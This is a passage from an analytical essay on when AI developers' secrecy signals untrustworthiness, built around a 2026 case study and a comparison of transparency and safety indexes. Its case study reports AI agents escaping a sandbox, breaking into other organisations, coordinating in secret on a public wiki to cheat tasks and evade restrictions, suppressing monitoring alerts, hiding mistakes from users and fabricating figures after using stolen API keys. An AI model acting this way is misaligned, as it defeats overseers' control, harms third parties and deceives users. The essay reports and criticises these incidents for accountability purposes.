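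User privacy exists to protect the user, so a company can hardly cite it to refuse a user's request for a record of their own conversation. It also does not cover tests that involve no users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a benchmark, so user privacy would have been a poor reason for OpenAI to withhold the transcripts, except for any passages containing Hugging Face's data.

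Legal exposure is harder to assess as a reason for secrecy. A company may have contracts that forbid it to reveal a supplier's data, and it is entitled to confidential advice from its lawyers. After an accident, it may reasonably avoid saying who was at fault until it knows what happened. These are reasons to withhold a contract, a legal opinion or a premature conclusion, but they do not justify hiding a danger from the people exposed to it.

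Bommasani and colleagues describe what can happen when companies hide evidence of harm. Tobacco manufacturers had internal research confirming that smoking was harmful, but publicly emphasised uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Litigation eventually exposed the evidence, and in 1998 the four largest American manufacturers agreed to a settlement estimated to cost them $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Secrecy may have delayed lawsuits in both industries, but it also became part of the case against the companies.

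Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers with sound practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits by disclosing those practices and having them verified, while developers with suspect practices would be the most vulnerable. If they are right, outsiders should give fear of litigation less weight than the other grounds for secrecy.

A company may also reply that it has disclosed everything the law requires. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains why that may not be enough. American securities rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Supporters of that approach argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Others want companies to disclose the risks they pose to people even when those risks never cost the company money. A developer could meet the investors' standard without disclosing a danger to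 people who will never be able to sue.

### The penalty on candour

A developer that reports its failures can look worse than one that hides them. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One monitors its systems closely, finds 15 and publishes them all. The other finds five and publishes one. A reader who counts published incidents will conclude that the first developer is 15 times as dangerous, although both had the same number of incidents.

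Olle Häggström's criticism of the GPT-4 release relied on doubts about the model that OpenAI had published. The criticism is reasonable, since admitting uncertainty does not make a release safe. But if a company had released a similar model and kept its doubts private, he could not have quoted them.

If readers punish candour in this way, companies will learn to avoid it, and may stop looking for problems at all. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might have to disclose what they found. A developer with weak governance may also use a competitor's published failings to argue that its own practices are no worse.

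This doesn't justify companies keeping their failures private. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Every operator covered by the rule had to report, so no mine looked bad merely because it was the only one reporting. Where disclosure is voluntary, readers have to allow for the fact that some companies report failures and others don't. They can ask who first revealed a failure, how the company found it, and whether it has happened again. When a company finds and reports its own failure, that is evidence of a problem, but also of a working monitoring system and some honesty. If a journalist or a victim uncovers a similar failure, readers have evidence only of the problem, or also of concealment if the company already knew.

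If outsiders treat a refusal to disclose as a bad sign but an admission as a worse one, a company with bad news does best to refuse. The strong conclusion can encourage openness only if a company that discloses a failure ends up with a better reputation than it would have had by hiding it.

### Tests for evasion

Outsiders cannot inspect what a company withholds, but they can check whether it says what it is withholding and why. A company acting in good faith can normally do both. OpenAI did this well with GPT-2, when it listed what it was withholding, gave a reason and promised a review. The exit papers that Revanur described did the opposite, because they forbade departing staff to reveal the ban on criticism. People cannot question whether a restriction is justified if they don't know it exists. In rare cases, a company is justified in hiding that it is withholding anything, as when a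 software flaw is so easy to find that even mentioning it would help attackers, but that secrecy should end once the flaw is fixed.

The reason for secrecy must also fit the information being withheld. Security can justify withholding the design of a monitor, but not the date of a safety test. If outsiders can't think of anything a rival, a thief or a terrorist could plausibly do with the information, the company probably has another reason for withholding it. But its lawyers may just be too cautious, so outsiders should ask the company to explain before concluding that it is being evasive.

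Good faith also requires a company to apply the same standard of secrecy to good and bad news. The comparison should be between headline results, because a test that finds a model can help make a weapon produces details that the company must hide, while a test that finds nothing may produce none. If a company announces every result below a danger threshold but no others, readers who follow the unravelling argument can infer the result from its silence. A company that needs to conceal whether its models have a certain ability therefore has to stay silent whatever the result, preferably under a rule it published before running the tests.

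Perhaps the most informative test is whether the company will show the material in confidence to a vetted evaluator. Most good reasons for keeping information from the public, competitors or criminals apply much less to a specialist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. But a company hiding poor practices has nearly as much reason to fear a competent evaluator as to fear the public.

Some illustrative numbers show the difference. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that a company is careful, and that 50% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones refuse to publish a certain safety assessment. After a refusal, the observer should think

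P(careful | refuses to publish) = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.38.

Now suppose that only 10% of careful companies refuse to show the assessment to an evaluator in confidence, but 60% of careless ones do. Then

P(careful | refuses confidential access) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14.

Refusing to publish lowers the estimate by 12 percentage points, and refusing confidential access lowers it by 36. If every company that refuses confidential access also refuses to publish, we can also use these figures to judge a company that will not publish but will give an evaluator confidential access.

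| What the company does | Out of 100 careful companies | Out of 100 careless companies | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the assessment | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Refuses to publish, but shows it to an evaluator | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Refuses both | 10 | 60 | 14% |

A company that withholds the assessment from the public but shows it to an evaluator does almost as well as one that publishes it. The 38% figure is an average over two very different groups, so an observer who considers only the refusal to publish will judge companies that show an evaluator too harshly and those that don't too leniently.

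The result depends on how demanding the evaluator is. If careless companies could choose a friendly one, perhaps only 15% of them would refuse evaluation. Of every 100 careless companies, 65 would then refuse to publish but accept the evaluation, compared with 40 of every 100 careful ones. The chance that such a company is careful would fall from 67% to 38%, which is what an observer would estimate from the refusal to publish alone. Evaluators may also be lenient because they fear losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors can share unflattering results without that fear.

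Even a careful company may sometimes refuse, which is why the example assumes that 10% of them do. It may be under a government secrecy order, or it may know of no evaluator with both the skill to understand the material and the security to protect it. It can still give its reason for refusing and name the conditions under which it would agree.

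## A test case: the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German website, and OpenAI said nothing publicly until reporters revealed it. Several other developers admitted that year, often late, that their agents had misbehaved in tests or broken into other organisations' systems. The German case is a good test of the argument because outsiders eventually learned what the agents did, roughly when OpenAI knew, and which questions it had left unanswered.

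### The DseWiki episode

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, AI agents began writing on it in large numbers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits by the agents. SiliconANGLE put the figure at about 17,000 posts. A letter from the American senator Richard Blumenthal to Sam Altman (Blumenthal, 2026) put it at nearly 20,000.

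The agents used the wiki as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise what they were doing. Some discussed using Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. One warned the others on 19 June that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order.

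The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to escape from a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. Fortune (2026) cites researchers who believe that a separate group of agents, which had permission to use the web, was responsible for the activity on public sites. But that permission did not necessarily cover posting. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told Reuters she doubted that OpenAI wanted its agents to write on the open internet or coordinate with one another.

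Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Their evidence that OpenAI was responsible was circumstantial. About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The visits would have been harder for a prankster to fake than the names.

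Reuters published the findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The spokesperson also said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, which was fair because Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it to OpenAI before publication.

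OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day in a post on X. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes its statement that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment found during training, evaluation and deployment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a franker line from the same post, that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. But Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI did not say in the post what it had known or when.

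### OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it

According to The Standard, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

People disagree about whether it was a security incident. Von Arx and Byrd found attempts to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that these amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders had reason to want to know about it, because thousands of messages about how to cheat on tasks make test results harder to trust.

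The second reason depends on dates. The most similar behaviour that OpenAI had reported was probably the agents' use of a message board in the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI did not disclose its part in that case until 21 July. Blumenthal cites the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June and acted to cut off the agents' access. If so, the resemblance to Hugging Face cannot explain why OpenAI said nothing for the first weeks, though it may have had in mind its earlier published findings on misaligned models. A second example also helps outsiders find out how common a behaviour is. METR had listed as an open question whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, and the wiki was evidence on that question.

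The spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have been included in a report on that incident. That justifies leaving the activity out of that report, but OpenAI did not publish a separate one about it.

In *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, Stan (2026) argues that OpenAI published categories of risk while withholding particular instances. That same week, for example, it disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. The distinction is useful because a general warning describes what a model might do, but not how often it has done it or whether the company's controls worked. The title goes too far, though, because if OpenAI cut off access in June, somebody there had noticed the activity, whether or not an automated monitor had.

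### The questions from Congress

After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders began asking about other incidents. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with detailed questions about their security incidents.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) sent a further letter listing what the reply had left out. He had asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or evaluation environments. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. It also did not answer his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, or how many of those cases it had disclosed to anyone.

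The footnote may refer to the wiki, but it could also refer to the events that led up to the Hugging Face attack, since agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. If Reuters' sources are right that officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, those officials almost certainly knew when the company sent its reply. OpenAI could argue that the wording of the questions didn't cover the wiki, because the agents were allowed on the web and were not "internally deployed" in the usual sense. But Casar's colleague Pat Ryan wrote that they had also asked whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Answering yes would not have revealed a trade secret or a dangerous technique.

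This counts against OpenAI more than its earlier failure to volunteer the story because, under step 6, outsiders had asked a fairly precise question, the company probably had the answer, and it gave no good reason for withholding it. If it was worried about copycats, it could have shown Congress the details in confidence.

Anthropic did not do much better. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026) records that the company failed to fully answer a majority of the questions and did not address the one about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. Both companies also declined to release their logs, which was easier to justify because logs can contain stolen passwords and working attack methods.

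### When the companies knew and when the public learned

According to OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered its own role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

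Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. The timing of Meta's case is unclear because Chan and Ortutay placed a Meta model's hack of another company only days before Mark Zuckerberg's August essay. They may have been describing a different incident or giving the date of the disclosure.

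| Company | Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model uploaded a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Agents shared files on a public website | April 2026 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | DseWiki | From May 2026, for about two months | By June, researchers suggest; "weeks" before 4 September, insiders say | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
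| OpenAI | Access to Australian government data (alleged) | June 2026 | Unknown | By 16 November 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI | RubyGems | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September 2026 | Third parties |
| OpenAI | Agents suppressed monitoring alerts | Unknown | Unknown | Early October 2026 | OpenAI |
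| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | Unknown | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Model hacked another company | Unclear | Unknown | August 2026 | Meta |
| Google | Cases within METR's count of dozens across the major companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | METR |

METR's total covers Google, but it doesn't show when any of Google's incidents happened or how the company handled them, so the nearly empty row for Google is not evidence of a clean record.

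The date a company learned of a problem matters most for judging its honesty, but that column is mostly blank. A company that finds a year-old problem and reports it that month has behaved well, though its monitoring may be poor. Readers who see only the dates of the incident and the announcement can't distinguish that company from one that knew all year and said nothing. OpenAI took one day to disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the victim had already gone public by then. It was silent about the wiki for at least a few weeks and perhaps for about three months.

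Outsiders have since found more apparent cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group of volunteers who said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers usually could not tell from the posts which company had run the agents. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

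According to step 4 of the argument, the company has most of the evidence. The wiki was a partial exception because the agents left their messages on a public page. If the agents had used a channel inside OpenAI, Von Arx and Byrd could not have found the messages.

### OpenAI's framework and its six reports

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, including incidents of this kind. OpenAI admitted that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it had often waited to report several cases together or had added them to the documentation for a new model.

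Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident and ask for it to be made public. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish. OpenAI said it would report cases before it had fully explained or fixed them, and Reuters quotes its promise to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reporting early addresses a common excuse for delay, since a company can investigate almost any incident for as long as it likes. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

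OpenAI released six reports along with the framework:

- An unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue long tasks, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 cases of such editing.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries to hide mistakes from users.
- A model asked to look up earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, which are passwords for software services, and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
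- A model worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, and when the user wanted a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared files through a public hosting site.

Some of these incidents are embarrassing, and OpenAI seems to have published them before any outsider found them, which counts in its favour. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes the first model's instructions at length, including the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments". A company trying only to protect its image would probably have left that line out.

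OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but one happened in October 2025, eleven months before it said this. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took at least five months to notice that case, and may have found it by reviewing old records.

Under the framework, OpenAI decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it is following its own rules. OpenAI said that the six reports were an initial set, not a full account of known cases, and that they did not show how often misalignment occurs or how severe it can be. This warning is honest, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI chose typical cases, mild ones or the ones it understood best. An annual total, with a count of the cases it had decided not to publish, would make that easier to judge.

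### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a claim that OpenAI's testing put the community at risk. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of any profits from misconduct, and a court order changing how the company tests its models.

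The state alleges both that the testing was dangerous and that OpenAI misled people about it. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI assured the public its testing was under strict controls and constant oversight while the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court accepted this claim, OpenAI's statements about safety would become evidence against it. The Federal Trade Commission official had suggested in 2023 that this might happen to companies that broke public commitments.

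The complaint also says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that the figure counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could describe anything from an agent that uploaded a file without permission to one that broke into another company.

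The accusation of obstruction is more relevant to the argument. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office said the attacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

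OpenAI replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and the new framework. It said the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

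As of mid-November no court had ruled on the claims. A complaint is one side's selection of the facts, and Bonta needs to persuade a judge that OpenAI behaved badly. He also sued less than three months after his office served its subpoena in September, which gave the company little time to review the records of 80 incidents, some involving thousands of agents. But OpenAI's reply lists what it has published, while the state's complaint is about what the company has withheld, so both accounts could be true.

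### Concealment or the lack of a standard

OpenAI's critics can read this record as concealment. Officials reportedly knew about the wiki and kept quiet, the company did not answer Congress, and it admitted several incidents only after outsiders found them. Nolan writes that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them not to talk. This goes further than Reuters, which reported that officials kept the episode quiet and that some people in the company resisted a broader investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, and nobody has shown that it destroyed records or lied about the wiki.

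On the more charitable reading, OpenAI had no agreed rule for what to report, to whom or how soon. No American law required it to disclose such an incident, and other developers were late as well. Without a rule, lateness is weaker evidence about any one company. To use invented figures, suppose that 70% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would disclose an incident late if there were no reporting standard. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a company was careful should then lower that estimate to 44% on learning that it was late. If a clear deadline reduced the shares of late developers to 10% and 60%, the estimate should fall to 14%. A careful company should therefore want a standard, because it would help outsiders tell the company apart from its careless rivals.

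But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. This shows that the company had thought about external reporting before the wiki episode became public, though it does not prove that OpenAI broke its own rules, because OpenAI could consistently say that the episode was not critical. OpenAI also did not need a standard to answer a direct question, so the charitable reading explains why it did not announce the episode in June much better than it explains the reply to Congress on 31 August.

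Both readings could also be partly right. Without rules, a company decides for itself what is worth reporting, and it will be tempted to decide that embarrassing incidents are not. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending to deceive. The evidence so far supports the claim that OpenAI knowingly withheld the episode, but not that it tried to stop others from discovering it.

One fact that would help settle the matter is when senior officials learned of the wiki. If they knew in June, they had a warning about agents coordinating in secret before they ran the July tests, and kept it from the public for about three months. If they learned in August, they were silent for a few weeks during a crisis, which is easier to excuse.

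It is also unclear when OpenAI told the European Commission. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters' story, OpenAI was willing to tell a regulator without a journalist forcing it to, and kept quiet only towards the public and Congress. If the report arrived afterwards, it is more likely that OpenAI was trying to conceal the episode.

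Internal messages would show whether staff proposed disclosing the wiki and what reasons others gave for refusing. They would support OpenAI's account if the refusals came from a worry that publication would help attackers or spoil an unfinished investigation, but not if they came from a worry about bad headlines during the Hugging Face crisis. The California case may make such messages public if it goes far enough.

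OpenAI's later conduct is also evidence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI had discovered this only recently, the report counts in favour of the new framework. The figure of 80 gives outsiders another test, since they now know there are incidents to ask about and can infer more from continued silence.

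None of this shows that OpenAI has a worse record than its competitors. It accounts for most of the table, but it has also been investigated more often, and it looked for incidents and published some of what it found. A developer that never searched its records would have fewer rows, so candour can make a company look worse. Casar asked Anthropic for a count much like the one OpenAI gave California, but Anthropic did not supply it, so nobody outside the companies can say whether OpenAI's count of 80 is high or low. A fair comparison would require each company's count under the same definition, the number of agent runs it covered, and an account of how thoroughly the company had searched.

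## Whether openness tracks trustworthiness

Steps 5 and 6 of the argument assume that companies with sound practices tend to be more open than others. If so, ranking AI companies by how much they disclose should put them in much the same order as ranking them by how carefully they work. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities score companies' disclosures, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades their safety practices. Eight companies appear in both rankings.

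### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in 2023 and covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens once people use it. For example, a company can earn one point for disclosing how much water it used to build the model and another for publishing a policy on protecting whistleblowers.

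The researchers asked 23 companies for a report. Seven wrote one: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the report themselves from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. They left out the other ten. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their draft scores with corrections or new information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

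The final average was 40.69 out of 100, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives as 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities, so readers could not tell whether a model had been trained on the answers.

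Companies changed less than the drop from 58 to 40 suggests. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Four companies were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by five or six points. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores.

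Some companies became less open, however. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta did not publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model.

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, still presents the December 2025 results. Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, so a citation with that date does not refer to a newer index. The scores mostly describe the models that companies considered their best around May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

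### What a transparency score measures

A company earns the point for risk evaluation if it tests its model for risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model. It earns the point even if the results are alarming. IBM, for example, reported that its Granite model scored 0.81 on avoiding leaks of personal information, where higher is better, but a score of 0.2 would have earned the same point. Similarly, a company can earn a point for publishing its risk thresholds and then release a model that crosses them.

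Only about 25 of the 100 indicators concern safety, covering risks, safeguards, monitoring after release and accountability. A careless company could therefore reach a high total by being frank about its data, hardware and electricity use. The total can also make a company look more secretive about safety than it is. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, largely because it disclosed almost nothing about data or computing power, but it earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on the safeguards built into its model, the same shares as Anthropic.

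IBM's position also differs from that of a frontier developer. It estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, and it sells mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. A frontier developer has more valuable methods to protect and may have test results that are more dangerous to publish, so its lower score does not by itself show that it is less careful than IBM. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

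The scores also depend on how much effort a company put into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. This is partly because a company can use its report to reveal things it had never published. But these companies also averaged 4.6 out of 6 on six indicators that depend on material that was already public, such as open weights, while the others averaged 3.5. They may therefore be somewhat more open in general.

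### Comparison with the AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts examined evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who campaigns against secrecy in AI.

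The institute has its own views on what companies should do. For instance, one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and the institute's table, but the text of the institute's results section gives OpenAI a C+. The table below compares the eight companies in both indexes.

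| Company | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Transparency rank | Safety grade, 2026 | Safety score (out of 4.3) | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | C+ | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | C | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | C | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | F | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | D+ | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | D- | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | F | 0.33 | 8 |
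| xAI | 14 | 8 | F | 0.65 | 6 |

The two rankings mostly agree. Their rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The same three companies lead both.

DeepSeek is the main exception. It released its model's weights and disclosed more about its computing power than most companies, but it earned no points for monitoring after release. The safety panel gave it an F for risk assessment and noted that it had no published safety framework. DeepSeek is fairly open about how it built its model, but people can learn little from that about what it does to keep the model safe. xAI did better on safety than on transparency, partly because it had published a framework, for which the panel gave it a D.

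Some of this agreement is expected, because information sharing is one of the six domains in the safety index. But that overlap does not explain much of it, since averaging the letter grades for the other five domains puts the eight companies in the same order as before.

The other grades also depend on what companies publish, which is a bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute says that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A careful but secretive company would therefore get a poor grade. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The panel had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the missing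 survey response.

The current-harms domain relies less on companies' own accounts, since much of its evidence comes from outside benchmarks, lawsuits and press reports. Ranking the eight companies by their grades in that domain alone matches the transparency index even more closely, with a correlation of 0.91. This is probably the best evidence in either index that more open companies are also more careful, but it is still weak because it covers only eight companies, six of which are tied in pairs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also large companies under close public scrutiny, which could explain both their better safety work and their fuller disclosures.

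The safety index does not cover IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the most open companies, so the comparison cannot show whether they are unusually careful.

Even a perfect match between the rankings would not show that the most open company is safe. The panel gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety, and it found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. In July, agents from one of the two highest-ranked companies, OpenAI, attacked Hugging Face, and the other, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. These incidents show that a high rank did not mean a company had its agents under control. They do not prove that the ranking was wrong, because lower-ranked companies may have had similar incidents that they did not notice or report.

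One disclosure was more useful than the overall grade. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Reviewers concluded that the risks of using models inside the company were still largely unassessed. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later were copies of an internal research model.

### Deception and selective disclosure

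The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the value of transparency in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which people give to the trustworthy and refuse to the untrustworthy. In her view, aiming for more trust in general makes no sense, because some people and institutions do not deserve it.

O'Neill thought that greater openness might do little to help people place their trust well. Transparency reduces secrecy, but she considered deception the main threat to trust, and an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive people. She also warned that people may write evasively if they know their words will become public.

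Some of the writing in the reports for the transparency index is bland. Anthropic's report gives the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects competitive advantages. IBM formatted almost every disclosure like the sample answers the researchers supplied. Neither company was necessarily deceiving anyone. IBM's approach made its answers easier to compare, but also shows that a company can learn what scorers want to see.

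A company can also mislead people with true statements. Suppose it runs 20 safety tests and its model passes 15. It publishes those 15 results, with the code needed to repeat the tests, and does not mention the other five. Every published result is correct and reproducible, but the model appears to have a perfect record. To prevent this, a company could publish its list of tests before running them and then report every result.

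Companies can also be selective about which topics they disclose. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published test results on their models' abilities, which help to sell the product. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

O'Neill's objection is persuasive against treating disclosure as good in itself, but much weaker against demands for specific evidence, because people usually need evidence to discover that someone has deceived them. For example, the public messages on DseWiki showed outsiders what OpenAI had left out of its earlier disclosures.

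### Seeing a system without understanding it

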